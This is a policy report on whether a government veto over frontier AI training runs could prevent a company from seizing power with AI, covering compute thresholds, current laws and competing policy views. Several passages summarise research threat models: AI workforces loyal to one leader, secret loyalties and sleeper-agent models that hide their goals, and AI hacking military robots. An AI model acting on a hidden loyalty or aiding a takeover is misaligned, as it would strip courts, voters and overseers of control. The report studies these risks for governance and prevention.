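# Can a Government Veto on AI Training Stop a Company from Seizing Power?

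## What a training veto is and how a company could seize power with AI

A training veto is a legal or technical requirement that a national government approve a large AI training run before it starts. People who want governments to have a say over powerful AI have mostly worried about dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. But a company that owns the most capable AI in the world, or a handful of people at the top of it, might also use that AI to gain so much power over a state or society that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check it. This would be a corporate power grab, and it is an open question whether a training veto would stop one.

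No country appears to have a training veto today, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading US AI company, has proposed one. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would let the government block training runs inside companies like his own.

### Training, compute and weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The developer starts with more or less random values, then uses software that runs text or other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over trillions of pieces of data, which takes weeks to months on many thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and enough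 chips can run the model.

Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training, on a large and varied dataset, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then improves its skills or changes its behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts. Post-training takes far less compute than pre-training but can still raise a model's capabilities, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but inference for a model with hundreds of millions of users can use far more compute over the model's life than its training did.

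"Compute" has two meanings here. It can refer to the chips themselves or to the amount of arithmetic they perform. The unit for the arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. (FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, as speed relates to distance.) For pre-training, a simple approximation gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

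A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and one with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26. Inference needs only the first two operations, so generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one.

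The formula is much of the reason compute appeals to lawmakers. A developer chooses the size of the model and dataset in advance, so it can calculate the FLOP before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) costs many millions of dollars, a threshold can cover the largest developers and leave out universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists these advantages but recommends a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

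One reason for the caution is that the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixteenfold, and a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

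Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but its ability at a particular task can jump. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose clearly above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring of the tests. Whatever the cause, an official deciding before a training run begins would know its size much better than its result.

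### From notification to veto

Some weaker rules resemble a training veto. Under a notification rule, a company must tell the government that it has trained, or is about to train, a model above a certain size. A reporting rule also requires details such as test results, safety plans and accidents. Officials may learn a great deal from these reports, but they have no power to block the training.

In pre-release testing, an outside examiner tests the finished model before customers get it. This doesn't necessarily prevent a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around a mandatory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release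 the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

The power to block releases makes the test enforceable. But it hardly constrains a company that plans to use the model itself rather than sell access, because the weights are already on the company's servers. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, can begin on the day training ends or earlier.

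A training veto lets the government block a model before it exists. Because the company needs approval, the run waits if officials are overworked or undecided. If the government only had the power to stop a run, the run would proceed unless somebody noticed it, judged it dangerous and acted in time.

The approval requirement can be enforced by law or through the chips themselves. A company that trains without legally required approval commits an offence and risks fines, an injunction or prosecution, but its chips keep working. A veto built into the chips relies on a hardware licence, a time-limited digital authorization without which an AI chip stops working or works only in a restricted way. The regulator can then enforce the veto by declining to renew the licence, without having to win in court. This requires chips designed for the purpose and a licensing mechanism that the company's own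 engineers cannot bypass.

### What counts as a corporate power grab

A company has seized power when courts and elected governments can no longer constrain it. For example, a court might rule against the company but be unable to enforce the judgment, or elections might continue but the winners be unable to govern without the company's consent. An AI company could earn trillions of dollars, drive most of its competitors out of business and lobby successfully for the laws it likes without seizing power, as long as courts could still fine it and a legislature could still break it up. It might also face rivals, or a government, with comparable AI. Many people would dislike that outcome, and competition law exists to deal with it. The boundary is blurred in practice, because ordinary success gives a company money, chips and customers that it could later use to seize power.

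*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, from the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how company leaders, heads of state or military officials could seize power with AI. The researchers consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and that a company could run in millions of copies. They argue that rulers, including dictators, depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. If AI does the work, a leader no longer needs their consent.

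From this they derive three risk factors, and a company stands in a different position towards each.

An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. The researchers worry most about armed forces, where robots might obey a head of state's illegal orders. A company needs the state's permission to fill an army or a ministry with its AI systems, but not to use them in its own offices. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, after managers successfully argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. The AI would then carry out instructions that some of the engineers might have refused or leaked, such as tampering with the next model.

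Such tampering could produce a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve the interests of a particular person or group. A chief executive could have the AI workforce build one into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into the systems they help design, and so on until a later model controls military equipment. Researchers have already demonstrated the principle on a small scale by making "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A company could plant a secret loyalty on its own, but the model would give it no control over soldiers until an army installed it. Forethought therefore treats both loyal workforces and secret loyalties as dependent on the use of AI in key institutions such as governments and militaries.

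A company could pursue exclusive access to powerful capabilities on its own. Its leaders would keep the best models for themselves, perhaps citing security, and their lead over everyone else would grow once those models did most of the research on their successors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe uses ranging from political strategy and propaganda to the rapid development of autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. The company's AI could also hack robots already in military service. They argue that controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The state still plays some part on this path, since hacking requires an army that already has robots, and somebody might notice the factories and testing grounds that weapons need.

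Exclusive access can also come about for good reasons. In April 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic judged its most powerful model, Mythos, too dangerous for public release and gave access only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies. Withholding a dangerous model to keep it from criminals also means that only its maker and a short list of partners can use it.

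This argument is based on how AI could enable a coup and on the history of human coups, because there is no AI-enabled coup on record to test it against. When Forethought published it in April 2025, the three researchers wrote that the risk factors required AI much more advanced than any that existed then. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders found such AI plausible within five or ten years.

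A training veto affects the risk factors in different ways. A secret loyalty has to be trained into a model, so an official who reviews training runs has at least some chance of finding it. But the company could add the loyalty during post-training, long after the government approved the model's pre-training. Loyal workforces and exclusive access depend mainly on who controls a model once it exists, so a veto helps against them mainly by preventing the model from being built.

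### The law in December 2026

None of the main rules now in force requires a company to get permission before training a model. China comes closest to a general system of prior approval, but its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and filings for services offered to the public, so the review comes after training. In the West, the rules and leading proposals range from voluntary cooperation to something close to a veto.

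| Rule or proposal | Standing | What brings a model within it | The government's strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force, voluntary for developers | Advanced cyber capabilities that make it a "covered frontier model" | Early access, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP of training | Fines for failure to publish or report |
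| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Fines, and removal of a model from the European market |
| US Senate draft (September 2026) | Under negotiation when reported | The most advanced capabilities | Blocking a release, subject to challenge in court |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Proposal | Frontier models | Blocking a release, an internal deployment or a training run |

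The European and Californian thresholds work as tripwires for paperwork and testing. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. In California, developers above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them must publish a safety framework. (How far either law reaches a model that never leaves the company is a separate matter.)

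Thresholds also differ in which compute they count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one once a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the governor rejected the bill in 2024. A training veto would need a rule like this, because otherwise a company could get approval for a modest run and do the important training afterwards.

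President Biden's order of October 2023 set a federal compute threshold, requiring companies to report on training above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. His own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), called for a voluntary framework, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help to choose those partners.

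The order also explicitly bars licensing. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers the development of new models as well as their publication, release and distribution, so it rules out a veto on training as well as on releases. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft from May and the final text both forbid that approach. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used another tool, export controls, against two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them for a time.

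Congress has considered going further on releases. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. None of the reported terms covers training. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, his colleague Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft is weak evidence of what Congress would pass, because no text has been published and the extent of the government's power is still in dispute.

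Amodei's outline does. It has five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block those that present an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, would check its safety practices and risk controls.
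4. A "speed limit" would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, by the account of Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a technology newsletter; Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.
5. The law would moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle matters most for a training veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's call for a state power to "block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" where these "present an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements. The proposal goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,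 which five months earlier, in June, proposed a power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) recounts that in September Amodei had suggested two methods for the fifth principle: limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or blocking models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second, with a qualified agency in charge. Parekh reads the second and fifth principles together as "something close to a license to train". They fall short of a license because, as quoted, they let the government stop a run but don't require the company to wait for approval, so a run that no official examines in time goes ahead. A capability limit is also harder to apply before training than a compute limit, because a developer can state the FLOP of a run before it starts, but nobody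 can measure the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. An agency would have to act on a forecast, or test the model partway through training and halt the run there.

The outline may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override him. Not everyone in the industry is asking for this kind of state power, either. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

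These measures also don't list a company's seizure of power among the dangers they address. By Stanton's account of the outline, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". Cruz has said the Senate talks concern biological or nuclear threats, and the June order focuses on cyber capabilities. An official could perhaps fit a corporate power grab under national security or "unacceptable risk to the public". But a model can pass every test for bioweapons and escape attempts and still be useful to a chief executive who wants to seize power, because the tests don't examine who controls the model or for what purpose.

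## Three views on whether a training veto would stop a company

Much of the argument about controlling training runs comes from people concerned about other dangers, so it needs adapting before it applies to a company whose AI does exactly what its owners want. Fewer writers discuss corporate power grabs directly. Together, these writers support three views: that chips are the best place to stop a company, that rules should apply to the company and its use of models, and that a veto would serve large companies or whichever government is in power. Some people, including Tom Davidson of Forethought, hold parts of all three.

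### Compute as the point of control

The standard version of the argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They compare the ingredients of an AI model and conclude that compute is the easiest to govern because it has four useful properties.

A frontier training run is detectable because its chips usually sit in one large data centre that draws a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.

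Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Computing power can be measured, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run. It also comes from very few suppliers. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the main type at the time.

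The researchers rate compute high on all four properties. They rate a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability, because a copy can be stolen and runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. They therefore argue that rules on deployment can't prevent the most severe harms without rules on development too. These harms include those from models that a company uses only internally.

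The paper also sketches a training veto. Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold cryptographic keys, and the chips would start a large job only once every keyholder had signed. Some nuclear weapons have a similar lock that takes several authorised people to open. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme dangers might justify it.

They don't discuss companies seizing power, and come closest when they remark that shared control would make it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else. Applied to a corporate power grab, the argument runs roughly as follows. A company can overpower a state only if its AI is much better than anything the state or its rivals have. To get much better AI, it has to train a much larger model, which requires a cluster of chips that the government can find and withhold. A government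 that can refuse large training runs can therefore keep any one company from getting far ahead.

A training veto is attractive because officials could refuse to let anyone build an overwhelming lead, and wouldn't have to work out what a chief executive is planning. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, but Sastry and colleagues reply that the very best models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Their reply applies well to power grabs, where what matters is how far ahead a company is.

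The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a company needs a large training run to gain a large lead. A company might instead pull ahead through better algorithms, or by running its existing models on a huge scale. To work against a power grab, the veto also has to restrain the leading company more than its rivals. If the government refuses all new runs above 10^27 FLOP when one company has already trained a model above that line, the veto preserves that company's lead because its rivals can't catch up.

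Anthony Aguirre proposes a stricter version in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would initially cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, about eight times the compute used in the earlier example of a training run with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. A second cap would limit how fast a model can run to 10^20 FLOP per second. Chips would enforce both caps through hardware licences that expire after a set amount of training or inference. Developers of the most capable systems would also have to guarantee, before development began, that those systems would be safe and controllable.

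Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so applying the proposal to corporate power grabs is again an extension. But the proposal also caps running speed, a significant addition because it would restrict a company that already has the model it wants. Aguirre concedes that the caps would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and that better algorithms might require lower caps or make compute largely irrelevant. Most importantly, Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI capable of disrupting a society. A company might not need superintelligence to seize power, so it could stay under the cap and still be dangerous.

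### Regulating the company and its use of models

According to the second view, a company gains power by using AI, and approval at the start of training comes too early to control how the company uses it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examines what happens when a company keeps its best systems for itself. Internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones and wider permission to change code or use company resources. The company can also use them for AI research, so that each model helps build the next. Outsiders see none of this. Apollo argues that the company could build up economic and political power to rival a state's, and that if it also lacked internal checks, a small group or even one person could use its AI to stage a coup.

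Apollo's remedies concern what happens inside the company. It recommends written rules on who may use the most advanced systems and for what, a technical team to monitor that use, and a separate board to supervise decisions. The company would also share information about the systems' capabilities with cleared staff and government agencies. A training veto provides none of these. Officials might learn from the approval process that a powerful model will soon exist, but once they approve the run, they have no further say in who instructs the model.

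Davidson goes further in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. A head of state would have to intervene in AI development to get exclusive access to the best models, whereas a company has it by default. Davidson sees few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies and expects them to use AI to increase their influence. His example is Elon Musk, who by Davidson's account altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views Musk liked. Changing a prompt, which is text the model receives when it runs, requires no training, so even a perfectly enforced training veto wouldn't apply.

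Davidson also sees obstacles for a company that don't depend on a veto. A secret loyalty would have to survive testing methods that don't exist yet, because someone could examine stored weights years later. Armed forces would probably use many specialised AI systems, and their contractors might notice a flaw in the designs. Davidson suggests strengthening such obstacles by separating the staff who shape a model's behaviour from those who test it, so that nobody can train the model to pass. Two companies' models could also check each other for hidden loyalties, and one could have the power to shut down a military robot that the other controls. This last safeguard needs at least two strong companies, so a veto that left only one would remove it.

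Davidson does want the government to monitor large-scale compute use, so his position is close to the compute view. The difference is that inspectors would look at how people inside the company use the chips, including people authorized to use them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the most detailed case against basing rules on training compute. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. It doesn't discuss power grabs, but several of its arguments apply to them too.

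The first is that compute thresholds miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Both models became more capable when they had more compute to reason with before answering, which training thresholds don't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 observers estimated its share at 10 to 20%.

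Lawmakers would also have trouble defining training compute. They would have to decide whether to count a failed run that had to start again, and whether all customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning during it. The hardest example is a company whose approved model discovers a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a stronger model below the threshold. The veto would not cover the new model, even though it covered the one that made the discovery. A company might build a lead this way if its AI does most of the research.

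Finally, some dangers depend on what a company does, not only on the model it trains. A company could secretly abolish an internal body that was meant to restrain it. Or it could use a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, where the risk depends partly on its staff, its strategy and its other software. A plan to seize power would resemble these cases, because a company could use a model to serve customers one day and use the same weights for a chief executive's private project the next.

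Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once because its maker rarely does anything later that makes a pill already on the market more dangerous. But a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The duties in their sample law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company could hardly avoid these duties by splitting up a training run or making it more efficient.

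Their proposal specifies which companies the law covers but not what those companies must do. Lawmakers could therefore combine it with a veto by requiring every company above the spending threshold to get approval for its large training runs and its most sensitive internal uses. The argument is much stronger against a veto based on the FLOP of a single run than against vetoes in general. Officials would also have a harder job than counting chips, since they would have to learn what a company does with its models day to day.

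Some proposals would limit how companies use their compute and their models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else. An alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended some months earlier, perhaps nine. Lifland and colleagues want to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, but both rules would also hamper a power grab. A company couldn't devote most of its chips to a secret project, and rivals would have nine months to catch up before a new model began to speed up its maker's research. Still, 5% of a very large company's compute may be enough for political strategy or hacking.

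### Capture, abuse and concentration

A veto also gives someone the power to decide which companies may build the best AI, and the third view is that this power would end up in the wrong hands. The regulator could come to serve the industry it is meant to check, which is known as regulatory capture, or the government could favour its allies. In the same paper that makes the case for compute, Sastry and colleagues warn that corporations may try to use the state's new power for their own ends, and that a system of vetoes could "concentrate enormous power" in those who hold them.

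Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading companies could use the arrangement in President Trump's June 2026 order to borrow the state's legitimacy, keep out competitors and entrench their political power. The National Security Agency decides through a classified process which models the order covers. The order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, and no limit on how long their privileged access may last. Government agencies design the framework with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group.

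This argument is about private power, though it concerns market dominance and political influence more than a coup. It is also about voluntary reviews before release, so applying it to a training veto is partly an inference. But according to the article, a mandatory version would lock in the same relationships. If so, a company could leave an approval process with official backing and fewer rivals, and be better placed to seize power than it would have been without regulation.

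Critics also object to the people asking for controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. People who favour regulation make a similar complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants the government to regulate AI, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

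Amodei admits to some tension. According to the November essay, Anthropic tries to draw its rivals towards safer practices, and this works better when it is the leading company. Amodei also says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission.

Support for controls extends well beyond one chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. Their request is poor evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for limits, and so would people who were sincerely frightened of what they were building. The details of a rule are better evidence, particularly who sets the threshold, whether the rule restrains the leader's existing models, and whether a smaller company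 can challenge a refusal. Karpf's and Noah's objections are strongest against rules that the companies write for themselves, and an independent agency with its own experts could partly address them.

Officials might abuse the veto to help a favoured company, approving its runs and refusing those of its competitors, which would give it exclusive access to the best AI. This danger grows with the officials' discretion. Lifland and colleagues think that limits based on a full assessment of each company's risks would be ideal if done well, but less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessments are subjective.

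Narrowing the grounds for refusal makes a veto harder for a government to abuse, but also less useful for stopping a company from seizing power. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June proposals, Amodei would let the government block the deployment of a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under this rule, the government could not block a model because it suspected the company of planning a takeover. Yet Amodei also warns in the essay that companies could seize power with AI, citing the East India Company and the American corporations of the Gilded Age, and says that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of the technology. To guard against a takeover by a company, he looks to regulation in general and to internal checks such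 as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

Supporters of a veto can reply that the situation is already bad. Davidson told AXRP that very little constrains AI companies now, and would prefer several regulated companies to a single national project. An agency that approved every training run would leave a company trying to seize power about where it is today. A veto would be worse than none if the agency approved one company's runs and refused everyone else's.

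### Five conditions for success

These views disagree about different stages of the same process. Suppose that a company starts something that would help it to seize power, such as training a much stronger model or putting an existing one to work on a takeover plan. For a veto to stop it, five things have to happen:

1. The activity is covered: the law or the chips require permission for it.
2. The government sees it.
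3. Officials judge it correctly, as something that they ought to stop.
4. They refuse permission.
5. The company obeys, willingly or because it has no choice.

The compute view gives reasons to be optimistic that a government could see the dangerous activity and enforce a refusal. People who would regulate the company itself mainly doubt that a training veto would cover that activity, which may not involve a large training run. People who fear capture expect officials to misjudge what they see or approve it anyway.

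The chance of success is the product of five probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(seen | covered) × P(judged correctly | covered and seen) × P(refused | covered, seen and judged correctly) × P(obeyed | all of these and refused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold, so the fourth is the chance that officials refuse an application once they understand the danger. That chance may be much higher than the share of all applications they refuse.

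With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

Four of the five conditions look likely to hold, but the veto stops the company only about a quarter of the time. The table shows what that figure would be if one condition were certain to hold and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Condition | Invented probability | Chance of stopping the company if this condition were certain |
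|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Seen | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Judged correctly | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Refused | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Obeyed | 0.9 | 0.29 |

Perfect detection, perhaps through a very expensive system of inspections and monitored chips, would raise the chance only from 0.26 to 0.29, while raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.47. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so if half of the dangerous activities need no permission, the veto fails at least half the time, however good the inspectors are. But if coverage were 0.9 and the chance of refusal 0.3, independence from the industry would matter most.

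Davidson reasons similarly about the danger itself, and puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, partly because a coup would need a couple of unlikely steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance. Davidson calls the 10% estimate "very made up", and it covers coups by presidents as well as companies.

The formula understates how useful a veto is because it leaves out some ways a veto could work. A veto could deter a company from trying. It could also stop a company by luck, if officials refuse a run because of a biological risk and never learn of the plot. And where a run has to wait for approval, a slow agency can delay it without evaluating it.

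The number of attempts also matters. If a plan needs two separate steps and the veto has a 26% chance of stopping each, it has about a 45% chance of stopping the plan (1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45). But if the company has two alternative routes to power, the veto must block both, and the chance falls to about 7% (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Both figures assume that the two outcomes are independent, which they probably aren't, since a gap in the law that allows one activity may also allow the other.

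Lobbying can affect several conditions at once. A company might persuade lawmakers to exempt internal use, which lowers coverage, and to cut the agency's budget for experts, which makes correct judgements less likely. It might also get a sympathetic official appointed to make the final decision. If these efforts reduced coverage from 0.5 to 0.4, correct judgement from 0.8 to 0.7 and refusal from 0.8 to 0.6, the chance of stopping the company would fall by nearly half, from 0.26 to 0.14, although no single probability would fall by more than a quarter.

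## What a company can do with models it has already trained

A training veto applies only to runs that have not started. A company that already has a powerful model keeps the weights, and it can copy them onto more chips, give the model new instructions or connect it to other software without any further training. It can do the same with a model whose training officials approved, because the approval covers the training run and the weights don't expire. Other laws might restrict how the company uses these models internally, but a training veto would not. How well the veto guards against a seizure of power therefore depends on how much a company could do with the models it already has.

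### How many copies a training cluster can run

Once training ends, the chips that did the work are free to run the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference about 2, which is enough to estimate how many copies they could run. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the length of the run in seconds. The cluster performs 6ND FLOP in that time, so:

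cluster speed = 6ND / T

Generating a token takes 2N FLOP. If the company uses the chips as efficiently for inference as it did for training, then:

tokens per second = (6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

In a period as long as the training run, the cluster that trained a model can generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, but the company also needed a faster cluster to train it in the same time.

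As an illustration, suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster processes about 3.47 million tokens per second during training. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the same cluster could generate about 10.4 million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second per copy, or somewhat over 2,000 words a minute, it could run about 208,000 copies at once.

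A real cluster would probably run fewer copies. During training, the chips process huge numbers of tokens in parallel. But a model generates its output one token at a time, and at each step the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, so their arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP per second. If inference uses the chips only a fifth as efficiently as training did, the number of copies falls to about 42,000.

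Those 42,000 copies could work around the clock, putting in as many hours as 175,000 people who work 40 hours a week. But an hour of a model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a skilled person's. The model may write a program in minutes and then get stuck on something a person could sort out with a phone call. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same weights.

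Other estimates cover longer periods or more chips. Forethought calculated in 2025 that a single AI project might run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, on the generous assumption that a model would need no more FLOP than a human brain to do the same work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production, to estimate that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents (copies that carry out tasks on their own) using the most capable models of October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion with cheaper models. These last two estimates are for the whole world, and Epoch AI, the research group that produced them, finds that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top AI companies. However, OpenAI and Anthropic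 grew faster than the industry in 2025.

A company can also run more copies of a model without any further training. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. If a company's own capacity to run agents grew at that rate, it could run 192,000 copies of last year's model, up from 42,000. The leading companies are buying more computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

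A company's need to serve its customers limits how many chips it can move to a private project. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*), so a company that moved most of its chips would have to turn away paying users. They would notice, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. It could more easily spare a smaller share, such as a tenth of the cluster in the example, which would still run about 4,000 copies.

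A cap on running speed would have to be quite low to prevent this. Anthony Aguirre has proposed a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters, the cluster that trained it would run at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of the limit. Even a cap that counted all copies of the model together would allow about a million of them.

### Using inference in place of training

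A company can also get better work out of an existing model by using more compute on each task. The model might reason at length before it answers, or make hundreds of attempts at a problem, with other software picking the best one. This extra inference can substitute for some of the compute a larger training run would have needed.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that multiplying inference compute by 100 to 1,000 usually has the same effect as using about 100 times more training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute has the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

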